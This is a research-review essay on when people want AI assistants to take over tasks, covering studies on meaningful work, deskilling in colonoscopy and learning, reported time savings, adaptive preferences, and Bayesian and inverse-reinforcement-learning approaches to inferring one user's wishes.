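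People may also care about authorship when nobody else is involved. Verasight's *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI* (2026) asked 1,000 Americans whether they agreed that a sense of purpose they had clarified with AI would still feel like their own. 22 percent agreed, 45 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Respondents were guessing about an unusual situation, and few tasks are as personal as deciding what one's life is for, so the result seems most relevant to requests such as writing a personal statement or working through a diary, where arriving at the answer oneself is much of the point.

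### Whether automation takes away achievement

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm make a more general case for doing difficult work oneself, arguing that achievement is an important part of what makes work meaningful. To achieve something, a person must bring about a worthwhile result through their own ability and effort, not by luck. As machines do more of the work, the person's contribution shrinks, even if the results improve. A radiologist who signs off on a machine's correct diagnoses may help provide an excellent service without achieving much herself.

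Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap. They compare it to the responsibility gap, a long-discussed problem in philosophy in which a machine causes harm and nobody seems to be to blame. In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects the comparison. He accepts that automation threatens people's achievements at work, but argues that nothing is missing in the way blame seems to be missing after an accident. The dispute is mainly about how to describe the loss, so his argument would do little to reassure the radiologist.

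People can still achieve things that machines do better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but winning a tournament is still an achievement, because the players set out to win with their own minds. So doing a task by hand isn't pointless just because an assistant could do it perfectly. But this argument applies better to hobbies than to jobs. A chess club exists so that people can play chess, whereas a hospital pays a radiologist for diagnoses and has little reason to let her make them herself if a machine is more accurate.

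Handing off easy work could also free people to attempt something harder. A scientist who no longer formats references has more time for experiments. But people don't necessarily use the time that way. Blank and colleagues found that households that took up ChatGPT spent much more of their time online on leisure. They may well have wanted that, but leisure wouldn't replace a lost achievement.

The argument does not apply to tasks that were never achievements. Few people look back with pride on an expense claim, so an assistant should not hesitate to fill one in for fear of diminishing the user.

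### Tasks that feel pointless

Expense claims may be the kind of work described in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 202 American workers about 171 computer-based tasks from their own occupations and collected 620 ratings in all. Workers rated five statements, based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", from one to five. The statements covered whether the task felt pointless, whether anything important would change if they stopped doing it, whether it failed to serve the organization's goals, whether they would be embarrassed to explain it, and whether they did it only for bureaucracy or appearances. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined the five into one score.

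Workers also rated their automation desire, using the question from Shao and colleagues. When perceived pointlessness was one standard deviation higher, automation desire was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). A worker who rates a task's pointlessness one standard deviation above average would therefore score about 0.8 points higher on automation desire than one who rates it one standard deviation below. This difference is clear, but smaller than the step from "slightly" to "moderately."

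The analysis controlled for task and occupation, so the result mostly reflects differences between people rating the same task. This makes the result more useful to an assistant than an average for each task, because it suggests that a person's own opinion of the task also matters. The cause is less certain, since someone who is fed up with her job may call everything in it pointless and want all of it automated.

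Perceived pointlessness is also different from low process value. Most of the statements are about whether the result matters, and hardly any are about what the work is like. A person may enjoy spending an afternoon choosing colors for slides that nobody will look at. Another may hate telling a family that their insurance won't pay, but never doubt that somebody has to do it well. An assistant that took over only the tasks that felt pointless would leave people with many important tasks they dread.

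### Whether AI is coming for the enjoyable tasks

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* examines AI exposure across the same 202 workers and 171 tasks. It finds that tasks likely to be exposed to AI score higher than other tasks for creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. Tasks that depend on relationships, emotional awareness and meeting in person are less exposed. The researchers warn that AI may cause "mass demoralization" by taking over the work people find most meaningful.

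The warning goes further than the evidence, because the measure of exposure comes from patents. A task counts as likely to be exposed if it scores above the 75th percentile on an index that matches task descriptions to AI inventions. Patents show what inventors were working on, which may differ a good deal from what current systems do well and from what employers choose to automate.

Most of the ratings came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, rather than from workers. To cover 10,131 tasks, the researchers had the model answer the survey as if it were a worker in each occupation. They checked its answers against the human ones by measuring how well raters agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Adding the model to the human raters increased agreement from 0.63 to 0.74. But when they shuffled the model's ratings among the tasks, agreement still rose by 0.079, compared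 with 0.108 for the real ratings. Nearly three quarters of the improvement could therefore come from adding a rater whose answers vary little from task to task.

For a single task, the model's rating differed from a worker's by about 1.1 points on the five-point scale, only slightly more than two workers differed from each other. The gaps between exposed and unexposed tasks are much smaller, at 0.29 points for creativity, 0.13 for happiness and 0.11 for freedom. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but errors from an assumption the model applies to many tasks would not. If GPT-4o tends to describe design work as joyful because people often write about it that way, the averages will reflect that stereotype. The researchers acknowledge that the model's ratings were more uniform and more optimistic than people's in some sectors. On questions about flourishing at work,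 the model rated running an orientation session for new employees 3.50 out of four, while human resources specialists rated it 1.69.

When the researchers repeated the comparison with only the human ratings, six of the seven differences were in the same direction, including those for happiness and freedom. Creativity was the exception, and the researchers suggest that the workers underestimated how novel their tasks were. That explanation is hard to accept because the study is about how workers experience their work, so their ratings should be the standard for judging the model's. The human sample was also a weak test because the researchers had chosen tasks partly for their high exposure, which reduced the contrast between the two groups.

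Even if the simulated ratings are right, the differences are modest. The happiness gap is about 0.2 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen exposed task has about a 56 percent chance of scoring higher on happiness than a randomly chosen unexposed task. That is a reason not to assume that AI will take only the drudgery, but it is weak evidence that AI is especially likely to take the best parts of people's jobs.

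### Cues for an assistant

Most of this research concerns jobs, products or groups of people, and none of it tested an assistant's guesses about what one person wants. It can still suggest useful cues to look for in a request, such as work the person has already done. Someone who pastes in two pages of a speech she has drafted has begun to make it hers, and is more likely to want comments than a replacement. If she sends only a list of names and a deadline, the assistant doesn't have this cue.

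The way people describe themselves is another cue. Someone who says "I'm a keen baker and my crust keeps coming out soft" wants to bake better bread themselves. Who will receive the result also matters. A landlord is unlikely to care who wrote a letter about a broken boiler, but a grieving friend may care a great deal who wrote a condolence note.

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* recommends letting people tick a box labeled "I want to do this part myself," after which the system would offer only suggestions or feedback on that part. It also proposes having people write down two or three ideas before the system drafts anything, and letting them accept or reject changes one sentence at a time. The study didn't test these designs. The tick box seems the safest, because it relies on what the person says rather than on a theory about which tasks are creative. Making everyone write down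 ideas first would annoy the many people who just want the draft.

Complaints about bureaucracy suggest that someone wants a task automated. If someone says a form is "just for the file," the assistant can reasonably offer to do all of it. Ghia and colleagues found that for tasks that felt pointless, workers preferred AI that was fast, simple and decisive, and cared less about precision or explanations.

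Acting on that preference is risky when the task matters to someone else. One nurse in the study rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful, and recording patients' information and vital signs as less meaningful. But the nurse on the next shift may rely on those records to notice that a patient is getting worse. Ghia and colleagues make a similar point about tasks that serve compliance or accountability, and conclude that automating such work can be a good way to preserve it. An assistant can reasonably take the nurse's ratings as a sign that she would like to hand over the record-keeping, but it still has to record details such as blood pressure accurately.

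## What changes after a task is handed over

When a nurse hands over her record-keeping, the change may affect what she is able to do, how her other tasks feel and how she spends her time. She may not foresee these effects when she asks for the change, so an assistant that correctly infers what she wants today could still leave her worse off in a year.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

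The best-known argument about automation and skill comes from industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a designer who tries to eliminate human operators still leaves them the tasks the designer couldn't think how to automate. Operators also have to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Something is usually wrong with the plant by then, so they need more skill than usual, but automation has given them less practice.

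Manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how an industrial plant behaves, which people build up by acting on it and seeing what happens. An operator who could once bring the plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments may overshoot it repeatedly after years of watching a screen. He will then find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his adjustment.

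Bainbridge also saw that the damage could take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand and could draw on that experience, but their successors would have none. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during each shift or, if that was impractical, having them practice on a simulator.

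The argument applies to an AI assistant only where someone will have to take over from it and do the job well. A family can order takeout if an AI system plans a bad dinner, but a doctor is supposed to catch a growth in a patient's bowel that the system misses.

### Losing a skill

Colonoscopy is one of the few kinds of work where researchers have measured what happens to an existing skill. Some clinics now use AI systems that mark possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), with direct evidence that doctors get worse at working unaided after using AI. The researchers looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI, either in the three months before the centers introduced it or in the three months after.

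The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these unaided examinations before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But doctors and patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the season, the mix of patients or some other change at the centers could account for part of the drop.

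A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp 5 millimeters or more across in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

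Both results may be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' unaided work while those doctors were using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have had little to lose, because AI hadn't improved their detection and they may never have relied on it.

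The Norwegian study does not rule out a small loss either. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds that an experienced doctor found a polyp were 0.93 times as high after AI as before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. Because there was no comparison group, we can't tell whether they would have improved more if they had never used AI.

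### Never gaining a skill

The evidence is stronger for people who hand over a task before they have learned to do it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students. One group practiced with an ordinary chat version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, another with a tutoring version that had safeguards to protect learning, and a third without AI. Compared with the group without AI, students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 percent better on the practice problems, and students with the tutor did 127 percent better.

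When the researchers then tested everyone without AI, the students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had it. The tutor gave hints without directly revealing answers, and its users did about as well as students who had practiced alone, according to KQED. These safeguards largely prevented the harm, but the huge improvement during practice brought no extra learning, so how well a student does with an assistant's help is a poor guide to how much they are learning from it.

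In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 working programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python code library none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI chat assistant able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 percent and the unaided group 67 percent, as InfoQ (2026) reports, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

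The researchers watched recordings of the assisted group and sorted nearly all of its members by how they had used the AI.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
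| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well as the unaided group, or better. The two people in the last row began much like the four in the first row and differed mainly in what they asked next. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Curious programmers may both ask more questions and learn more, whatever tool they have.

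The paper doesn't prove that AI makes its users "slower and dumber," a reading that the programmer and blogger Sean Goedecke objects to in *How does AI impact skill formation?* The AI users weren't slower, and the quiz measured only what people knew about one library, Trio, within about an hour of first using it. Participants also received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to study. An engineer who needs Trio only once might be happy to have a working program, even with a quiz score of 39 percent.

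Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They expect AI agents to reduce learning more, since agents require people to write fewer questions. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that learning requires.

When judging a request to automate a task, it matters whether the person would lose a skill or never gain it. Someone who has cooked for 20 years knows what she is giving up, can notice that she is getting worse and can probably recover with practice. Someone who has never cooked hasn't experienced the value of doing it himself, and he may only find out later that he needed the skill.

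### When a lost skill is worth the hours

People lose many skills without missing them. Few people who rely on a phone for directions want to go back to paper maps, and hardly anyone regrets forgetting their friends' telephone numbers. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact wording of code will matter less as AI tools spread, and they left code writing out of their quiz. They also cite accounting software, which took over raw calculation and let accountants spend their time on better bookkeeping and tax strategies.

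This is a good reply to the claim that every lost skill is a harm, but it is weaker when people need the skill to judge the machine's work. An accountant who no longer adds up columns can still see that a total is absurd, but a programmer who never learned how Trio handles errors may not notice that the AI's code handles them badly. The reply also leaves out enjoyment. A pianist who stopped practicing because software could play the pieces would lose the pleasure of playing, however good the recordings were.

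To see how the hours might balance, suppose the treasurer of a small charity spends an hour a week on its accounts. An AI system could save him that hour for 50 weeks a year over three years, or 150 hours in all. There is a 20 percent chance that during those years he will face a problem the system can't solve. If he is out of practice, it will take him 100 hours longer than it would have otherwise. If S is the hours saved, p is the chance of needing the skill and L is the extra hours it costs to be without it:

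Expected gain = S − p × L = 150 − 0.2 × 100 = 130 hours

He should hand the accounts over. Now suppose a trainee accountant could save the same 150 hours. She has a 60 percent chance of moving into work that depends on this skill, and without it she would need two extra hours a week there for three years, or 300 hours:

Expected gain = 150 − 0.6 × 300 = −30 hours

The same hand-off is a mistake for her. But she could do the accounts for the first 25 weeks and then hand them over. If she learned enough in those weeks to cut the later loss from 300 hours to 50, her expected gain would be 125 − 0.6 × 50, or 95 hours, which is better than either handing everything over or keeping it all.

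Counting hours this way assumes that every hour saved is worth an hour of something else. In the earlier illustration of DeSerpa's formula, saving an hour of cooking was worth only $5 to a woman who valued an hour elsewhere at $20. If the treasurer likes his accounts as much as she likes cooking, his 150 hours saved are worth 37.5 hours of free time. Subtracting the expected 20 hours leaves a much smaller gain of 17.5 hours.

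The answer depends heavily on how often people turn out to need the skill (p) and what happens to them when they do (L). The studies of deskilling measure how far a skill drops, but not p or L. In colonoscopy, most of the harm would also fall on patients, so a calculation that counts only the doctor's hours would miss it.

### Going back to unaided work

Handing over a task can also change how the next one feels. In four studies by Wu and colleagues (2025), more than 3,500 participants did common work tasks such as writing a Facebook post, drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. According to Fortune (2025), some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it, while others did both without help.

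People did better work with AI. The performance reviews they wrote, for example, were longer and more analytical. But when they moved on to a different task without AI, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11 percent and their boredom rose by 20 percent, according to the researchers' summary, which the American Association for Physician Leadership republished. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same among people who had worked without AI throughout.

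Wu and colleagues suggest that AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most stimulating. This could explain why the first task was dull, but it doesn't directly explain why people were bored by a second task that they did alone. Loss of control doesn't explain it either, because people's sense of control recovered once they were working alone. A simpler explanation is the contrast between the two tasks, since writing an email from scratch may feel more tedious to someone who has just watched a machine produce a good performance review in seconds.

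The result conflicts with the assumption in Krueger and colleagues' sum that the benefit of one activity doesn't depend on the others. If handing over the morning's report makes the afternoon's unaided work duller, an assistant that counts only the time saved in the morning will overestimate the benefit. The size of the error is unclear because the tasks were short and researchers had assigned them. People may feel differently about work they chose to hand over, and the boredom may pass within the hour.

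How people use AI also seems to matter. In an experiment with 269 people and a survey of 270, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026, excerpted by beSpacific) found that relying on AI reduced people's confidence in their own ability, their sense of owning the work and how meaningful they found it. Collaborating actively with the AI lessened these effects. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of writing, found that several ways of dividing the work saved time, but that a passive role in the early creative stage could lower both satisfaction and quality. Stronger writers may suffer more from being left out of that stage. An assistant that offers to "get you started" with a first draft may therefore take over the part a good writer would most like to keep.

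### What is left of the job

Handing over a task usually creates a smaller one, checking the result, which can be both unpleasant and ineffective. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which a system performed worse when operators had a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. She also notes that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour.

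Office workers do some checking and correcting of AI output, though how much is uncertain. The Journal of Accountancy reports that in a November 2025 survey for the business software company Workday, 85 percent of employees saved one to seven hours a week by using AI. But about 40 percent of that time was spent correcting, rewriting and verifying what the AI produced, according to Particle News. At that rate, someone who saves five hours has a net gain of three. The survey covered only full-time employees of companies with at least $100 million in revenue, so it is a poor guide to workers in general.

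Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) suggests a lighter burden. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. Workers used 66 percent of AI outputs as they were or with minor edits, and largely redid only 5 percent. Light editing could mean that the outputs were good or that workers didn't check them closely. It is also a poor measure of effort, since a lawyer may spend an hour reading a contract before deciding to change nothing.

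Checking is one reason why wishes about single tasks don't add up to a wish about a whole job. Shao and colleagues asked workers about their tasks one at a time, and each answer takes the rest of the job for granted. Suppose a translator spends two hours a day on manuals, two on contracts and four on novels. She gets one point of enjoyment per hour from manuals and contracts, five from novels and none from checking a machine's translations. Her day is worth:

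2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 24 points

She would happily hand over both the manuals and the contracts. If checking the machine's translations takes one hour and she spends the three hours saved on novels, she has seven hours of novels and her day improves to 7 × 5, or 35 points. But her employer may fill those three hours with more machine translations to check. She then has four hours of checking and four of novels, worth 20 points, and is worse off than before even though she handed over both tasks she wanted to. If the machine also drafts the novels, she spends all eight hours checking and enjoys none of that time.

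A March 2026 survey by Epoch AI found that AI had replaced existing tasks for 27 percent of employed people who used it for work and created new ones for 21 percent. Epoch AI did not ask whether people preferred the new tasks.

### Whether people get the time back

Most workers don't yet save much time with AI, but a few save a great deal. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers. A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9 percent said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. In information technology, 74 percent of workers reported saving at least an hour, compared with 20 percent in hospitality and service.

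Other surveys also find modest typical savings. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that, among workers who had used AI in the previous week, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour and 31 percent said one to two hours. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog puts the saving at 2.2 percent of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, up from 1.6 percent in 2024.

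Workers seem to save time more often when they hand over more of a task, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. In the July survey, workers saved time on 37 percent of tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53 percent where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Epoch AI points out that people may be spending longer on some tasks because AI lets them do more or better work, so a task that takes longer is not necessarily a failed hand-off. One in five workers said AI now handled a task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. They had already delegated these tasks, so the change is weak evidence of which of their own tasks they want to keep.

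Who gets the saved time depends partly on the employer. Among workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66 percent said their employer had expected more work from them since it became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it. Demanding employers may also push AI harder, so the spread of AI need not be the cause of the higher expectations. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* describes demanding more output as the default in companies that haven't decided what the saved time is for. In Korea, by contrast, Suh and Oh found that workers took most of their gain as leisure on the job. An accountant's wish to save an hour on invoices might well depend on the kind of workplace they are in.

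All these surveys rely on people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a more rigorous test with experienced software developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). METR also found that developers' estimates of how much AI sped them up were unreliable.

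That result comes from tools that are now well out of date. In its latest update, METR (2026) describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first experiment, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

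METR considers the true speedup likely to be larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The experiment therefore lost the people and tasks for which AI was probably the most useful. Some developers declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

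### Wishes that adapt

The developers' reluctance is also a clue to how wishes change. Philosophers use the term adaptive preferences for wishes that adjust to what people have or can get, as when Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. AI can cause the opposite adjustment, in which people get used to help and come to find working without it intolerable. One developer told METR that too much work without AI felt like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

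He may have learned how much time he used to waste. But he may also be out of practice, so that working without AI is harder than it was, or unaided work may only feel worse by contrast, as it seemed to for the people Wu and colleagues studied. In each case he sincerely wants to use AI now, and an assistant that refused to help would make him miserable. But his wish suggests that he was right to start using it only in the first case, where he has learned something true about the time he saves.

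People's wishes don't always adapt to a hand-off, however. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process back to manual. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that people who tolerate a hand-off haven't always come to want it.

Adaptation is a particular problem for an assistant that learns from a user's history. Suppose it drafts a man's emails for a year because he accepted the first draft without much thought. The hundreds of drafts he has accepted are weaker evidence that he wants his emails written for him than they seem, because the assistant helped create that wish. He may accept the drafts now mainly because writing has become slow and awkward for him. The evidence would be much stronger if he had sometimes written emails himself during that year and kept coming back to the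 assistant.

### Finding out that a hand-off was a mistake

Asking people whether they regret handing over a task is a weak check, because people adapt. Someone who is used to the help may not remember enjoying the task, and someone who never learned the skill has nothing to miss. Recording beforehand what a person hopes to gain would be more informative. If a man says in January that he is giving up cooking to spend more time with his children, he can use a time diary in June to check whether he has. If he spent the time on email instead, he has some reason to reconsider, even if he feels no regret.

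Tests of skill also need a baseline. Pedersen and colleagues measured the same doctors before, during and after their use of AI, and other studies would do well to build on that design. A stronger version would also test the doctors on unaided work during the period of AI use, when the loss in Poland appeared. It would include a randomly chosen group who went without AI, because ordinary improvement can hide a loss of skill.

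Ratings of enjoyment would miss some mistakes. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, both groups reported enjoying the tasks a good deal, although the aided group had learned much less. But the unaided group rated their own learning higher, so people may be partly aware of what they are missing. An assistant trying to detect lost learning would do better to ask users how much they learned than whether they enjoyed the task.

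The most direct test would be to give the task back for a while. A woman who has handed over her cooking could cook again for three weeks, answer prompts at random times about how she feels, and then choose whether to continue. If she kept cooking, the hand-off was probably a mistake for her, or had become one. If she gave up after two days, the result would be harder to interpret, because a task feels worst when someone is out of practice.

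METR's experience suggests that the people most attached to AI would refuse such a trial, so the results would make hand-offs look worse than they are. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay to keep people taking part. But shorter trials would be less useful here, because people need time to get back into practice before they can judge how the task feels.

Some tasks happen only once, so a person who hands one over can't take it back later. A woman who handed over her speech for her brother's wedding won't get another chance to write it. Researchers could ask many speakers a year later how they feel about their choice, and compare those who wrote their own speech with those who didn't. But any difference may exist because the people who chose to write cared more from the start.

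## Working out what one person wants

An assistant that gets only one chance to respond to a woman's request for a wedding speech has to judge what she wants before it starts. Its knowledge of people in general gives it a prior, which it can improve using her request, anything she attaches, and whatever it remembers about her.

### Reading the request

The verb in a request is the most obvious cue. "Write me a speech" suggests that the person wants a finished text, while "can you look at my speech" suggests that they want to do the writing themselves. But people also choose words out of habit. Someone who has learned that AI systems respond well to commands may type "write" when they only want a draft to react to.

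The wording of a request may not show how much of the work a person wants to hand over. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. In 41 percent of them, people asked for the whole output at once instead of breaking the work into steps, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people see AI as something to delegate to. Yet the researchers classified 72 percent of conversations as led by the person, with the AI assisting. At least 13 percent of all conversations must therefore fit both descriptions, so many people who asked for everything at once still directed the work.

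The amount of detail in a request is also ambiguous. A page of instructions may mean that the woman wants to control every line, or only that she is afraid the speech will be bad. Requests in the study were about 21 percent more specific for high-stakes tasks than for trivial ones.

A draft is usually stronger evidence that a person wants to write the speech herself, but it can mislead if she has given up on it or if someone else wrote it. Someone who has abandoned three openings may hate writing the speech, and a best man who pastes in the speech his cousin gave last year probably means it as an example to follow.

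A person's role doesn't settle whether they want to learn from a task or just get it done. A student writing an essay is probably meant to learn from it, but the same student may just want a letter to her landlord written, and many people who aren't students want to learn. Shao, Zhao and colleagues found that the AI taught the user something in 67 percent of the conversations they could assess, and only 15 percent of those conversations concerned academic work. The 67 percent measures what the AI did, so some of those users may have been taught when they only wanted an answer.

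### How far one remark should move the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much an assistant should change its mind after a remark. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the remark = odds before the remark × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the remark if the woman wants to write the speech herself, divided by its probability if she wants it written for her.

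To use invented numbers, let the prior that she wants to write it be 0.5, which makes the odds 0.5/0.5, or 1. She then says that she has a draft and is stuck on the ending. If 40 percent of people who want to write their own speech would say something like this, compared with 10 percent of people who want one written for them, the likelihood ratio is 4:

odds = 1 × 4 = 4

probability = 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8

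Suppose a man makes the same remark, that he has started and got stuck, about an expense report. If nine in ten people want theirs done for them, the prior odds that he wants to do his own are 0.1/0.9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 0.44, or a probability of 0.31, so the assistant should still think he would probably like it finished for him.

Each further remark multiplies the odds. If the woman adds that the wedding is tomorrow, and this is twice as likely from someone who wants the speech written for her, the likelihood ratio is one half and the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.67. But a remark should change the odds only by the information it adds to earlier remarks. An assistant that treated "I have a draft" and "I'm stuck on the ending" as two separate clues, each with a ratio of 4, would reach a probability of 0.94, which is too high because almost everyone who is stuck on an ending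 has a draft.

The result also depends on a likelihood ratio that nobody seems to have measured. A ratio of 2 would give 0.67 and a ratio of 8 would give 0.89. To measure it, researchers would have to collect people's requests and separately ask them whether they wanted to do each task themselves.

Even if 0.8 is right for the speech as a whole, the assistant needs a separate estimate for the last paragraph. Being stuck on the ending makes it more likely that she wants to write the speech, but it may also make it more likely that she would gladly let someone else write that paragraph.

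The calculation also assumes that she already knows what she wants. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, argue that people often discover what they want only by looking at possible results. Their example is a person who asks for an essay with a "unique" tone but can't say what kind. After seeing one version that feels too emotional and another that feels too distant, the person realizes they want something revealing but restrained. The researchers trained models to offer options while a user's wishes were vague and to refine the text once those wishes became clear. In a test with 75 people doing writing tasks, the models improved satisfaction and saved time.

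The wishes in that research concern the finished text, but a wish to do the writing may emerge in the same way. The woman might not realize she wants to write the speech herself until she reads a competent draft that sounds nothing like her. But the assistant may also create the wishes it seems to uncover. The simulated users in Kim and colleagues' training could only discover preferences they already had, so the training can't show how often an assistant creates new ones in real people.

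### Edits, corrections and memory

If she rewrites the stories in a draft and leaves the thank-yous alone, she probably wants the stories to be hers. But people also rewrite text because it is bad or because a mistake would be serious. In the Claude conversations, people substantially reworked the output in 46 percent of trivial tasks and 60 percent of consequential ones. Shao, Zhao and colleagues also note that people may edit a text after leaving the chat, so an assistant can easily mistake a draft she later heavily rewrote for one she accepted.

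Small actions are even harder to interpret. *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone in a design program who keeps undoing their work. They may be confused, or they may be refining the design on purpose. Someone who moves a picture around and then puts it back has made no visible progress, but may have learned that they like it there.

An explicit correction is probably the best evidence of what a person wants because it states a wish directly, but it can be hard to tell how far the wish extends. If someone tells an assistant editing her speech to "leave my jokes alone," she may mean these jokes, everything funny she writes, or every part of this speech. An assistant that guesses too broadly will withhold help she would have liked.

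Memory raises the same problem over a longer period. If she let the assistant write a toast for a colleague's leaving party, that is only weak evidence that she would want it to write one for her brother's wedding. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. Coco rates each inference about the user from 1 to 10 for how long it is likely to remain true, and is instructed not to treat what is on the screen as proof of a lasting preference. These precautions are sensible, but even a preference that lasts for years may apply only in some situations, such as on weekdays.

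### Why behavior can't settle the question

When the woman hands over the speech, she may dislike writing, she may enjoy it but have no time this month, or she may have a deadline tonight. DeSerpa's formula implies that dislike of a task and lack of time can both lead someone to hand it over. Watching her for longer would help distinguish the two. If she writes her own speeches in quiet months and hands them over in busy ones, lack of time is the more likely reason.

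A deeper problem remains however many situations the assistant sees. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone wants from how they behave. Behavior depends both on what a person values and on how well they choose:

behavior = planner(values)

The planner is the process, mistakes included, that turns a person's values into choices. An observer sees only the behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that many combinations of planner and values fit it equally well. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, picked out the most extreme case, a person who always chooses the opposite of what they want. A woman who hands over the speech may want to be rid of it and choose well, or she may want to write it and always choose the opposite.

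These two explanations predict exactly the same behavior, so the likelihood ratio between them in Bayes' rule is 1, and observing that behavior never changes their odds. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, makes this point about any pair of theories with identical predictions. In physics, the choice between such theories hardly matters because the forecasts are the same. It matters a great deal for an assistant, which would help one of these women by writing the speech and the other by leaving it alone.

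Mindermann and Armstrong showed that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations can't distinguish the true combination of what a person wants and how they err from others that would lead an assistant to serve that person very badly. The assistant also needs assumptions about how people err, which it can't get from observation alone.

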